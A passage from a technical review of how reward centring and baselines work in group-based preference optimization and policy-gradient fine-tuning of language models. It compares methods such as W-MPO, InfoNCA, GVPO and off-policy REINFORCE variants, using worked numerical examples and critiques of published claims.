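W-MPO did better on all four measures, but each win rate has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a difference is about two points, so even the gain of 3.1 points for Llama-3 could be due to chance. In a second test, the models trained on a fixed set of responses that other language models had written and GPT-4 had scored from 0 to 10. W-MPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.4% to 20.3% for Mistral and from 18.4% to 20.1% for Llama-3. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions, the Mistral model fell from 13.2% to 12.8%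 and the Llama-3 model rose from 18.4% to 18.5%.

From these results, Gupta and colleagues conclude that contrast based on the responses' deviations, "not just their absolute reward", plays a critical role. The comparison can't support this, because neither method uses absolute scores. MPO sorts the responses by comparing them with each other, and W-MPO adds weights. The two methods may also have sorted the responses differently. In the main comparison, MPO used the two best and the two worst of the five responses, whereas W-MPO's formula splits a group at its mean. If the four selected responses scored 10, 3, 2 and 1, MPO would count the 10 and the 3 as preferred, but W-MPO's formula would count only the 10, because the mean is 4.

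A test of centring would keep the dividing line fixed and weight each response by its absolute score, as e^(αS), instead of by its distance from the mean. This weighting is equivalent to the signed version of W-MPO because the mean cancels. The test would therefore compare the paper's own two formulas, a comparison the paper does not report.

The fixed-data test provides some evidence about the dividing line. One variant of MPO treated only the best response as preferred and the other three as rejected. The length-controlled win rate fell from 18.4% to 15.2% for Mistral and from 18.4% to 17.3% for Llama-3. For Mistral, moving the line had a larger effect than adding the weights.

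Using more responses also seems to help. The Llama-3 model's results improved steadily as the group grew from two responses to eight. The paper offers a theorem to explain such gains. With k preferred responses per prompt, the expected error in an average attribute of the model's responses, such as their length, is at most a constant divided by √k. The proof assumes that the trained model reproduces the average of the preferred responses it was trained on. The theorem therefore concerns sample size and doesn't justify choosing one weighting or dividing line over another.

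### InfoNCA and the mean of the exponentials

InfoNCA, which Chen and colleagues introduced earlier in 2024, doesn't sort the responses at all. It turns the scores into a target share for each response,

target = e^(S/τ) / Σ e^(S/τ)

and trains the policy's own shares, which are proportional to π(y)/π_ref(y), to match. The temperature τ controls how sharply the target favours high scores. As Gupta and colleagues derive, the push on each response is its target share minus its current share.

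Adding a constant to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the target by the same factor, so InfoNCA doesn't depend on a reward model's zero point either, and subtracting the mean would change nothing. It does have a dividing line, but not at the mean. When the policy equals the reference policy, each of the G responses has a share of 1/G. A response gains if its target is larger than that, which happens when e^(S/τ) is above the group's average of e^(S/τ). In terms of scores, the line is at

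τ log((1/G) Σ e^(S/τ))

The exponential gives high scores more weight, so the threshold between upward and downward pushes is never below the ordinary mean. With scores of 9, 8, 4 and 3 and a temperature of 2, the threshold is 7.33, compared with a mean of 6, and the pushes are +0.33, +0.10, −0.20 and −0.22. With scores of 9, 7, 4 and 4, the mean is again 6 but the threshold is 7.08, so the response that scored 7 is pushed slightly down, whereas centring on the mean would push it up.

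At high temperatures the line moves down to the mean. For a small x, e^x is approximately 1 + x, so the target share is approximately

(1/G) (1 + (S − M)/τ)

Subtracting the current share of 1/G leaves (S − M)/(Gτ), the centred score times a constant. InfoNCA's first step is therefore the ordinary centred update, although the mean does not appear in its formula.

The target shares also explain the odd order in the signed version of W-MPO. When τ is 1/α and the policy equals the reference policy, W-MPO's softmax shares equal InfoNCA's targets (0.575, 0.349, 0.047 and 0.029). InfoNCA raises or lowers each response towards its target. W-MPO pushes a rejected response down by the full share, so it pushes a rejected response with a smaller target down less.

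The two losses also differ in where they lead the policy. InfoNCA's loss is lowest when the policy's shares match the targets, while W-MPO's loss keeps falling as the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero. Gupta and colleagues consider InfoNCA's end point suboptimal because poor responses keep some probability. This criticism is questionable, because at that end point π(y)/π_ref(y) is proportional to e^(S/τ), which is the standard solution for maximizing the average score with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At a temperature of 2, the probability of the response that scored 9 rises by a factor of 20 relative to that of the response that scored 3, and a lower temperature would separate them further.

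### Powers of the deviation, REFA and AMPO

An early version of the SWEPO paper also allows weights that are powers of the deviation. A response's e^z is then |S − M|^p times its DPO factor, with p equal to 0, 1 or 2. Setting p to 0 gives MPO. Setting p to 1 gives the responses in the running example weights of 3, 2, 2 and 3, which produce pushes of +0.3, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.3, equal to the centred scores divided by 10.

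The match is exact for any group when the policy equals the reference policy. Deviations above the mean always add up to the same total as deviations below it, so A equals B, and every push works out as

cᵢ = (Sᵢ − M) / Σ|Sⱼ − M|

The first step is a centred policy gradient update that divides by the sum of the absolute deviations, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Of all the weightings in the paper, this one carries the group mean over from policy gradients most faithfully. It also behaves better than the exponential weighting near the mean. In a group that scores 9, 6 and 3, the middle response has a centred score of zero. The exponential weight with absolute deviations and an α of 0.5 pushes it down by 0.10, but would push it up by 0.08 if its score were slightly higher. With a power of 1, its weight is zero whichever side of the mean it is assigned to.

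Squaring the deviation needs more care because it removes the sign. The paper also puts the power inside the exponential, as e^(α(S − M)^p) up to a sign, so deviations of +3 and −3 both become 9 when p is 2. Changing the power from 1 to 2 can therefore make the weights depend on the size of the deviation alone, and reverse which rejected responses the loss pushes on harder. The paper's algorithm avoids this problem only because it computes the powers without using them, and builds the loss from signed deviations instead.

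Two related methods from the same research group also use the signed form. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) drops the reference policy and replaces the DPO term with β times the response's average log-probability per token. It again splits the responses at the mean, and it multiplies the rejected sum B by a constant γ to adjust the penalty on rejected responses. The weighted variant adds α(S − M) to each logit, so the mean again cancels and only determines where the responses are split. Gupta and colleagues used this variant mainly with fixed responses and reliable scores. With newly generated responses, they were more worried about noise in the reward model and found that the unweighted loss performed well.

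They also argue that the loss lifts all preferred responses together and reduces competition between them. The first claim is true because no preferred response gets a negative coefficient. But within the preferred set, each response is pushed up in proportion to e^z, so the one already ahead gains fastest. A single preferred response can bring the preferred share close to 1 while the others hardly move, and the loss then stops raising them.

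Active Multi-Preference Optimization (AMPO) deals with groups that are too large to train on in full. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, have the policy write many responses, keep the best one as the preferred response and select k others to reject. They tried three ways of selecting them. The simplest takes the k lowest scores. Another sorts the responses into clusters with similar meanings and takes the worst from each. The third chooses k responses so that every response has a selected one close to it in meaning, with more importance given to covering the bad ones. A response's importance there is

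e^(M − S)

which is highest for the lowest scores. The factor e^M is common to all responses, so the mean has no effect on which ones this method selects.

The loss then adds signed deviations from the mean of the selected responses. Because the algorithm has already chosen the best response as the preferred one, the mean doesn't separate preferred from rejected responses either, and removing the mean from AMPO's algorithm would change nothing. The signs also work against the selection. If two rejected responses score 0.1 and 0.6 on AMPO's scale of 0 to 1, the selection gives the worse one 1.65 times the importance of the other. But with α equal to 1 and equal probabilities, the loss pushes the better one down 1.65 times as hard as the worse one.

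### Weighting pairs by their score gap

A different way to put the size of the scores back into a contrastive loss is to leave the logits alone and multiply each pair's loss by a weight. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, do this for routing and packing problems, where a small neural network builds a solution step by step and a formula gives its exact value. Their loss compares every pair of solutions to the same problem. The weight on a pair is

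w = 1 + λ × (score gap / average gap in the batch)

This weight is meant to bring the loss closer to REINFORCE, where each pair's coefficient on g₁ − g₂ (response 1 being the better one) is proportional to the score gap. Zhang and colleagues prove that the mismatch between the two updates' coefficients limits the distance between the updates, provided that gradients are bounded and the pairs come from the current policy. They note that this doesn't establish better results or convergence.

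The loss that they actually use is closer to the centred update than the formula for w suggests. It includes both directions of every pair, with a weight of w on the correct order and 1 on the reverse order. If P is the probability that the loss assigns to the correct order, the coefficient on g₁ − g₂ is proportional to

w(1 − P) − P

When both solutions are equally likely under the policy, P is 0.5 and the coefficient is (w − 1)/2. The constant 1 cancels, leaving a multiple of the score gap. Summing this over all pairs gives the centred update, up to a scale factor.

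The coefficient reaches zero when P equals w/(1 + w) and is negative above that. If a batch contains only the group with scores 9, 8, 4 and 3, the average gap is 3.67. With λ equal to 1, the loss for the pair scoring 9 and 3 is minimized at a P of 0.73, and the loss for the pair scoring 9 and 8 at a P of 0.56. Near ties therefore don't drive the policy to extremes, as an unweighted DPO loss on a fixed pair can.

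Zhang and colleagues report that the weighted loss beat both the unweighted loss and policy gradient baselines across a wide range of problem sizes. The weighted loss suits routing problems especially well because the gap in value between two routes is exact, while a gap between two reward model scores is less reliable. The starting condition is also harder to meet for language models because the loss has no reference policy, so P depends directly on the responses' log-probabilities, which can differ by dozens of units between a short answer and a long one. P is then near 0 or 1 from the start unless β is very small.

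### How far the policy gradient analogy goes

In both a contrastive group loss and a centred policy gradient, the coefficients sum to zero and adding a constant to every score has no effect. With suitable weights, the first step can also be identical. Later steps differ because the coefficients of the contrastive loss depend on the policy's current probabilities as well as on the scores.

Suppose the weights are the absolute deviations and training has reduced the logit by 2 for the response that scored 3. Its coefficient shrinks from −0.3 to −0.055, while the coefficient of the response that scored 4 grows from −0.2 to −0.27. In a centred update on the same four responses, the weights would still be −3 and −2. Under the contrastive loss, as in DPO, the downward push on a response weakens once it has fallen far enough relative to the others, so training can reuse the same responses for many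 steps.

The greater difference is that moving the zero point is harmless in one method and not in the other. A baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, so a developer can choose it purely to reduce noise. In MPO, the mean decides which responses are preferred, and moving it changes what the policy learns. Let p be the fraction of the group that scores above the line. When the policy equals the reference policy, e^z is 1 for every response and the update is

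β (1 − p)(g⁺ − g⁻)

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the average gradients of the preferred and rejected responses. For a large group of fresh responses and a fixed line, g⁺ − g⁻ averages ∇p / (p(1 − p)), as it does for pass-or-fail scores. The expected update is then β ∇p/p, which is β times the gradient of log p. MPO therefore starts by increasing the logarithm of the chance that a response scores above the line. With the line at 6, it makes no distinction between an 8 and a 9. Raising the line to 8.5 gives the policy a different goal.

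Using the group mean as the threshold rewards the policy for beating its current average as often as possible, which doesn't always raise that average. With a threshold of 6, turning two 9s and one 5 into 7s counts as progress, even though the total score falls by 2. Weighting responses by their distance from the mean reduces this problem because 9s then count for more than 7s.

Pass-or-fail scores avoid the problem, because all responses above the mean are equally good, but MPO still balances prompts differently from centring. In a group of eight with one correct response, MPO gives that response a coefficient of +0.875, and in a group with seven correct responses it gives each of them +0.018. The ratio is 49 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 for centred scores. A wrong response gets −0.125 in both groups, so a lone failure on an easy prompt doesn't get the extra weight it would get from centring.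 Weights equal to the absolute deviation restore the balance within each group, but they also make the total size of the coefficients the same in every mixed group, so the hardest and easiest prompts count for more than they do under GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

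## Centring with responses from an older policy or a fixed dataset

W-MPO can train on a fixed set of responses, and policy gradient methods often have to use old responses too. Generating a group of responses takes time, and scoring the group can take minutes or hours if each response is a program or an agent's session on the web. Many developers therefore run generation in parallel with training, or take many training steps on the same batch. By the time the model is trained on a response, the policy has changed, and the proof that a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient no longer applies.

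### What the baseline adds when the policy has moved

Suppose the responses come from a distribution μ, which gives response y the probability μ(y), while g is still the log-probability gradient of the current policy π. If nothing corrects for the difference, the average update is

E_μ[(S − b) g] = Σ μ(y) S(y) g(y) − b Σ μ(y) g(y)

With fresh responses the last sum is zero, but with old ones it generally isn't. The leftover term is the gradient of a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π is from μ and is zero only when they are equal:

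KL(μ‖π) = Σ μ(y) log(μ(y)/π(y))

Only log π(y) depends on the parameters, so the gradient of the divergence is −Σ μ(y) g(y). The average update is therefore

E_μ[S g] + b ∇KL(μ‖π)

Raising the baseline pushes the policy away from the data, and lowering it pushes the policy towards imitating the data, whatever the scores. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) derives the same term. When π equals μ, the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero, which recovers the on-policy result.

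Suppose a policy has only two possible responses, A, which scores 9, and B, which scores 8. An older version of the policy wrote each half the time, and the current version writes A 90% of the time.

| Baseline | Average update on old responses | Average update on fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.15 | +0.09 |
| 8 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| 8.5 (the data's average) | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| 9 | +0.45 | +0.09 |

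Without a baseline, the old responses push the policy strongly towards the worse answer, because they contain more of it than the policy now produces. Centring corrects the direction, but the push stays at +0.25 however rarely the policy now produces B, because B still makes up half of the old data. With fresh responses, the push would shrink as B became rarer.

*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related problem in training that runs generation in parallel. Centred scores add up to zero, but the loss multiplies them by log-probabilities. Once the policy has drifted, the log-probabilities of the better and worse responses can be on different scales, so their contributions to the loss no longer balance.

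### When the baseline passes the data's average score

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where training on old responses ends up. Their theory covers a policy with a separate logit for each response. If S̄ is the average score of the data, the logit of response y changes at the rate

μ(y)(S(y) − b) − (S̄ − b) π(y)

The first part stays constant during training. When b is below S̄, the second part acts as a brake that grows stronger as a response becomes more probable, so the policy settles on a mixture. When b equals S̄, the second part is zero and every logit moves at a constant speed, so all the probability eventually goes to the response with the largest μ(y)(S(y) − S̄), barring ties. When b is above S̄, the second part boosts responses that are already probable, so the result can depend on where the policy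 started.

The group mean is an estimate of S̄, which puts plain centring exactly at the tipping point. (Including a response's own score still only shortens the expected update by (G − 1)/G.)

Suppose the old policy answered the sky question with a response scoring 9 in 10% of cases, one scoring 8 in 60%, and the ocean answer, which scores 3, in 30%. The average is 6.6. The formulas of Arnal and colleagues give these end points:

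| Baseline | Share of the 9 | Share of the 8 | Share of the 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 10% | 60% | 30% | 6.60 |
| 0 | 13.6% | 72.7% | 13.6% | 7.45 |
| 3 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 8.17 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 93.8% | 0% | 8.06 |
| 5.4 to 6.6 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 8.00 |

Centring raises the average score but eliminates the best response, because that response was rare in the data. The best response's rate is 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.24, while the rate for the response that scored 8 is 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84. If the developer then generates new data from the trained policy, the best response will not be in it. With a baseline below 5.4, the policy still produces the best response after the first round, and later rounds increase its share until the policy produces almost nothing else.

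Baselines above the average can do worse than that. Suppose the baseline is 9 and a policy starts out giving the ocean answer 90% of the time, with the rest split evenly among the other answers. That policy ends up giving only the ocean answer.

Arnal and colleagues prove more generally that if the baseline is below the data's average score, no round lowers the average score. If the baseline is also below some lower threshold, repeated rounds reach the best response. A very low baseline keeps both guarantees but slows learning.

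They checked this on a bandit problem with 100 options, with scores drawn at random between 0 and 1. The data's average score was about 0.54. In a single round of training, higher baselines did better as long as they stayed a little below 0.54, but no policy averaged more than about 0.89, while the best option scored 0.999. The final policy kept many options when the baseline was below 0.54 and only one when it was above. Over 40 rounds, policies with a baseline at or above the average got stuck. Policies with baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, just below the average, also finished lower than those with baselines of 0.5 or less.

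A language model's average score differs from prompt to prompt, so a fixed baseline would be too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. Arnal and colleagues therefore used the group mean plus a constant shift δ in their language-model experiments. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics problems, with groups of eight responses and scores of 1 and −1. They updated the model that generated the responses only every 250 steps.

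Arnal and colleagues tried shifts from −0.5 to +0.3 for Llama. Training accuracy rose as the shift approached zero from below. At zero and above, accuracy collapsed on both the training and the test problems, sooner for larger shifts. With a shift of zero, the collapse came only at the very end of the run, but it happened in all seven repeated runs. They suggest a shift of −0.1, which made training more stable, but say that larger experiments are needed. They also report faster learning and better final accuracy than GRPO on the same delayed data.

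With scores of 0 and 1, the same shift would be −0.05. The shift also lets groups with uniform scores affect the model. If all eight responses are wrong, a shift of −0.1 gives each a weight of +0.1.

Two later papers give the shift opposite signs. Decugis and colleagues write the baseline as the mean plus δ and class the method among those that favour failures, which requires a positive δ. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, write it as the mean minus a positive δ. Cao and colleagues are right, because the original formula adds δ but the recommended value of δ is negative, which lowers the baseline and gives successes more weight. Decugis and colleagues found that runs that favour failures deteriorate, but this isn't evidence against the recommended shift, which favours successes.

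*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also describes a lowered baseline. It splits the loss into the ordinary centred loss and a term that trains the policy to imitate the older policy's responses.

An outside comparison gives the method moderate support. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), it averaged 48.4% across seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. The method did better on four benchmarks, including MATH-500, where it led by nine points, but worse on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems. GRPO differs from the method in more than its baseline, so the two-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the shift alone.

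### Baselines with clipped importance weights

A developer who knows the old policy's probabilities can correct for the mismatch by multiplying each response's update by its importance weight, π(y)/μ(y). The μ(y) cancels in the average, which leaves the on-policy gradient. In the two-response example, the weights are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the average update is +0.09 with any baseline.

The correction is often too noisy to use, because the weight of a whole response is a product over its tokens. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens only 1% more likely than the old one did, the weight is about 21,000. Developers therefore clip the weights, which makes the baseline affect the average update again.

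In the standard form of Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), Le Roux and colleagues give a weight of 1 to responses whose scores are positive after subtracting the baseline, and a weight of π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1, to those whose scores are negative. The latter therefore have less effect as the policy becomes less likely to produce them.

Without this fading, a loss on old data has no lower limit, because training can always reduce it by pushing a bad response's log-probability further towards minus infinity. In the theory of Arnal and colleagues, the probabilities still settle, but the logits of the eliminated responses keep falling. This is harmless when every response has its own logit, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all responses, so pushing a few of them down without end can damage the others. Le Roux and colleagues saw this with Llama 3 8B. When they trained it on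 old responses with scores of 1 and −1 and no correction, it first improved on grade-school mathematics and then collapsed. By the end, most of its output lacked even the phrase that should introduce the answer.

They then tested how the baseline interacts with TOPR. Before any clipping, a baseline of c gives each correct response a weight of 1 − c and each wrong one a weight of −(1 + c). Changing the baseline therefore changes the correct responses' share of the total weight, much as adding or removing correct responses would. They prepared two datasets of 50,000 responses, one with 10% correct and one with 50%, and varied c so that this share ran from 1% to 100%.

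Test accuracy was highest at a share of about 10–20% in both datasets and fell markedly above 50%. Centring always gives a share of exactly 50%. In the half-correct dataset, the average score is 0, but a share of 10–20% corresponds to a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8.

TOPR thus works best with a baseline well above the average, whereas Arnal and colleagues recommend one below it. The likely reason is that TOPR gives failed responses less weight as the policy becomes less likely to produce them, so it can rely on them heavily at first. In the experiments of Arnal and colleagues, only the baseline limited the influence of failed responses.

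Le Roux and colleagues object to relying on the baseline for stability. The baseline generally has to fall to the lowest score to guarantee stability, and failures then have no effect. In their experiments, training on correct responses alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than training on both correct and incorrect responses. Arnal and colleagues' shift of −0.1 is far smaller, so it keeps most of the information in the failures, but nobody has proved that it keeps a neural network stable.

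### How centring removes log Z

A penalty for moving away from the reference policy makes a much better case for the group mean. Suppose the goal is the average score minus β KL(π‖π_ref). The best policy, which has the same form as InfoNCA's end point, is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(S(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(S(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

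S(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

If Z were known, a developer could adjust the policy until the right-hand side matched every score. But Z is a sum over every possible response, which no computer can evaluate. It does, however, depend only on the prompt, so it is the same for the whole group. With r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), as in DPO, and r̄ for the group's average of r, subtracting the group mean from both sides leaves

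S − M = r − r̄

The unknown term cancels out for the same reason that a reward model's arbitrary zero does. DPO removes log Z by comparing two responses, and centring removes it for a group of any size.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, turn this equation into a training method called Group Variance Policy Optimization. Its loss is half the sum of the squared mismatches,

½ Σ [(rᵢ − r̄) − (Sᵢ − M)]²

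and a step against its gradient moves the parameters along

β Σ [(Sᵢ − M) − (rᵢ − r̄)] gᵢ

The loss is also proportional to the variance of r − S within the group, hence the name. If the policy starts at the reference, every r is zero and the first step is the ordinary centred update times β. As the policy changes, r − r̄ approaches the centred scores and the updates shrink.

In the two-response example, let β be 1 and the reference policy write A and B equally often. The best policy then writes A 73% of the time. Its r is +0.38 for A and −0.62 for B, and subtracting their average gives +0.5 and −0.5, the same as the centred scores. If the policy overshoots and writes A 90% of the time, the weights become −0.6 for A and +0.6 for B, which pulls it back. Plain centring on the same older responses would keep pushing it towards A.

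The best policy satisfies the equation on every response, so it doesn't matter how often each response appears in the data. Zhang and colleagues prove that this policy is the only one that minimizes the expected loss, as long as the source of the data could produce every response the reference policy could write. The method needs neither importance weights nor the old policy's probabilities.

They point out that language models meet this condition because they give every token some probability. That is true of the full distribution, but developers often sample with settings that exclude unlikely tokens, which breaks the condition. A finite dataset also has no scores for responses it doesn't contain, even if its source meets the condition.

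Zhang and colleagues also claim that a single optimum keeps training out of poor local minima. That doesn't follow for a neural network, where training can get stuck at poor parameter values even if only one policy is best. The extended version, *GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), claims only that the method has a well-defined target. It also applies the method to distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher. The two models can divide text into tokens differently because the weights apply to whole responses.

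In practice, the target changes each round because the published algorithm starts the round by resetting the reference policy to the current policy. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves per round rather than in total. If every round reached its optimum, ten rounds would produce the same policy as a single round with a β one tenth as large.

### Which baselines keep the best policy in place

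Cao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a more general setting. They call an update consistent if the best policy is a stationary point, meaning the average update there is zero. They consider updates that weight each response in any way and subtract any baseline that depends only on the prompt and the current policy.

Without a penalty, a consistent update must use full importance weights for every response whose score differs from the baseline. With a penalty, the update can instead subtract the penalty from each score and use a baseline that equals β log Z at the best policy. The average of S − r over the data is one such baseline. In the two-response example, S − r is 8.62 for both responses at the best policy, so each gets a weight of zero regardless of their proportions in the data.

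The group mean thus qualifies only if the developer subtracts the penalty from each score before averaging. RLOO does this but GRPO doesn't, so the result doesn't justify GRPO's use of old responses.

The definition of consistency is strict. In the two-response example without a penalty, a baseline of 8.5 leads the policy to the better response but still counts as inconsistent, because the update does not stop once the policy reaches that response. The failure is more serious in the three-response example, where centring eliminates the best answer.

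The result for the penalized case also assumes that each action determines the next state. This holds when a model writes text by itself, since each new token is just added to the ones before it. It can fail when an agent uses a live website or talks to a person, because the same action may get different replies. S − r is then no longer constant for the best policy, and training with the group mean as the baseline generally moves the model away from that policy.

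For finite data, Cao and colleagues bound how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. It requires the data to cover every policy that training could produce, not only the good ones. It also assumes that the log-probability ratios are bounded and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss.

Lowering the baseline by a constant δ relaxes the coverage requirement. It encourages the policy to imitate the data, which discourages it from moving to responses that the data cover poorly. The guarantee then compares the trained policy with any policy that the data cover well, so good coverage of a single strong policy is enough.

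This gives a theoretical reason for Arnal and colleagues' shift, but it doesn't support the size they chose. In the theorem, δ is (G − 1)/(2G√n), which shrinks as the dataset grows. For groups of eight and 10,000 prompts, it is about 0.004. The theorem also requires the penalty, which the objective in their experiments did not include.

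## What goes wrong in small groups

When every response comes from the current policy, using the group mean as a baseline does not change the direction of the expected update. But the mean of a small group can be far from the policy's true mean score, which gives individual responses the wrong weights even when every score is correct.

### Good responses with negative weights

Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, and one response scores half a standard deviation above the policy's true mean. It should get a positive weight, but it gets a negative one whenever the other G − 1 responses score higher on average. Measured in standard deviations of the scores, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√(G − 1), so the probability of a wrong sign is

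1 − Φ(0.5 √(G − 1))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Group size | Wrong sign, response half a standard deviation above the mean | Wrong sign, any response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 25% |
| 4 | 19% | 17% |
| 8 | 9% | 12% |
| 16 | 3% | 8% |

The values in the last column fall slowly because they include responses that score very close to the true mean. The correct weight for these responses is almost zero, so a wrong sign does little harm.

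These errors cancel on average because the expected value of the leave-one-out mean is the true mean. They therefore only add noise, which is the remainder in Zhou and colleagues' formula. In a group of two, the response in the example gets a negative weight 31% of the time and more than twice the correct weight another 31% of the time.

The argument fails when the method divides by the standard deviation. In a group of two, GRPO then gives +1 to the better response and −1 to the worse one, however far apart they are. The average value a response gets therefore depends only on how often it beats another sample. A response half a standard deviation above the true mean gets +0.38 on average, while a response two standard deviations above it gets +0.95, which is 2.5 times as much for a deviation four times as large.

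### Uniform groups

With pass-or-fail scores, a small group often contains no contrast at all. If each response passes with probability p, a group of G is uniform with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The formula is symmetric, so a prompt with a 90% pass rate produces as many uniform groups as one with a 10% pass rate. The G responses in a uniform group provide no training signal. A developer who knew that the true pass rate was 10% could still get a little signal from eight failures by giving each a weight of −0.1.

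With plain centring, uniform groups don't reduce the expected gradient beyond the usual factor of (G − 1)/G, which already accounts for them. They do make the gradient estimate noisier. At a pass rate of 1% and a group size of eight, about 12 of every 13 visits to the prompt have no effect, and the remaining one has a large effect.

Some developers discard uniform groups, which avoids computing their gradients. This doesn't affect the update as long as the developer still divides by the original number of groups. Replacing the discarded groups can change the update, and this is relevant to a dispute about whether the group mean is biased.

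### The conditional-bias dispute

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, study only mixed groups, which have at least one pass and one failure. They compare each centred score with S − p, the value it would have if the developer knew the true pass rate p. They prove that, on average, the centred score in these groups is too low when p is below one half, too high when p is above one half, and correct when p is one half.

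The cause is selection. On a hard prompt, groups of all failures are much more common than groups of all passes, so removing uniform groups mostly removes low averages. The average baseline in the groups that remain is

(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

If p is below 1/G, the baseline is too high in every mixed group, because a single pass raises the group mean to 1/G. The error shrinks as groups grow. At a pass rate of 10%, the average baseline in mixed groups is 0.29 for groups of four, 0.18 for groups of eight and 0.12 for groups of 16. Yang and colleagues extend the analysis to graded scores when training skips groups with nearly equal scores. They also show that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the error.

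They conclude that the model learns too little from hard prompts and exploits easy ones too much. The case of p = 0.1 and G = 4 seems to support this conclusion. In a mixed group, a correct response gets +0.68 on average, compared with an S − p of +0.90. A wrong response gets −0.28 on average, compared with an S − p of −0.10.

The shortfall for correct responses comes almost entirely from including each response's own score in the group mean, rather than from selection. Including it multiplies the expected weight by 3/4, which reduces 0.90 to 0.675. With the leave-one-out mean, correct responses in mixed groups would get +0.901 on average, slightly more than the 0.90 they should get.

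Selection does cause the excess for wrong responses, but uniform groups offset it. Only 27% of wrong responses are in mixed groups. The rest get an advantage of zero, so the average over all wrong responses is −0.075, which is again 3/4 of the correct value.

With k correct responses out of four, the whole update is (k/4)(1 − k/4)(g⁺ − g⁻), where g⁺ and g⁻ are the average gradients of the correct and wrong responses.

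| Correct responses | Probability | Factor on g⁺ − g⁻ | Probability × factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 29.16% | 0.1875 | 0.054675 |
| 2 | 4.86% | 0.25 | 0.012150 |
| 3 | 0.36% | 0.1875 | 0.000675 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0675 |

The expected value of g⁺ − g⁻ is the same in every mixed group, and the true gradient is p(1 − p) = 0.09 times that value. The total of 0.0675 is 3/4 of 0.09, so hard prompts lose the same fraction of their gradient as all other prompts. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this loss.

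In the revised version of their paper, Yang and colleagues accept that the group mean is unbiased over all groups and that their results concern only the groups that training retains. The title makes a broader claim than the theorem supports.

Selection changes the balance between prompts if the developer keeps drawing new groups for the same prompt until a mixed one appears. At a 10% pass rate, only 34.4% of groups are mixed, so redrawing multiplies the prompt's expected update by 1/0.344, or about 2.9. At a 50% pass rate, the factor is only 1.14. The hard prompt therefore gains influence relative to the medium one.

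DAPO fills the gaps with groups from other prompts instead. A prompt with a 10% pass rate supplies a mixed group in 34.4% of attempts, which exactly offsets the factor of 2.9. If the developer draws prompts at random, the expected contributions of all prompts grow in the same proportion, much as if the learning rate were higher.

### Reweighting by difficulty

Yang and colleagues propose History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW) as a remedy. It keeps a running estimate of the pass rate across all prompts and treats a prompt as hard if its group's pass rate is below that estimate. Let M be the distance between the group's pass rate and the estimate. On a hard prompt, HA-DW multiplies the weights of correct responses by e^M and those of wrong responses by e^(−M). On an easy prompt, it does the reverse. A constant scales all the weights.

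Suppose one response in four is correct and the running estimate is 0.5, so M is 0.25. With a scaling constant of 1, the correct response's weight rises from +0.75 to +0.96, and each wrong response's weight shrinks from −0.25 to −0.19. Subtracting a baseline of 0.17 instead of 0.25 and multiplying by 1.16 would give the same weights. In this group, the baseline moves closer to the true pass rate of 0.1.

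But weights that depend only on which responses passed can't change the direction of a single prompt's expected update, for the same reason that fixed weights can't. HA-DW can only change how noisy the updates are and how much each prompt counts. With plain centring, groups of four and a running estimate of 0.5, it increases the expected update by 19% for prompts with a 10% or 90% pass rate, and by 2% for those with a 50% pass rate. In this case, HA-DW doesn't reduce the influence of easy prompts. A higher running estimate would favour hard prompts over easy ones.

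Yang and colleagues also prove that HA-DW reduces the conditional error if the scaling constant is within a certain range. That range depends on the group's pass rate, so one constant may not work for every group.

Yang and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems using GRPO and two of its variants, GSPO and DAPO, each with and without HA-DW. Adding HA-DW raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks in all nine combinations of model and method, by between 0.9 and 2.9 points. With GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Base went from 46.5% to 48.7% and Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.6% to 52.5%. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 3.4 points on the harder levels, while its results on easier problems hardly changed.

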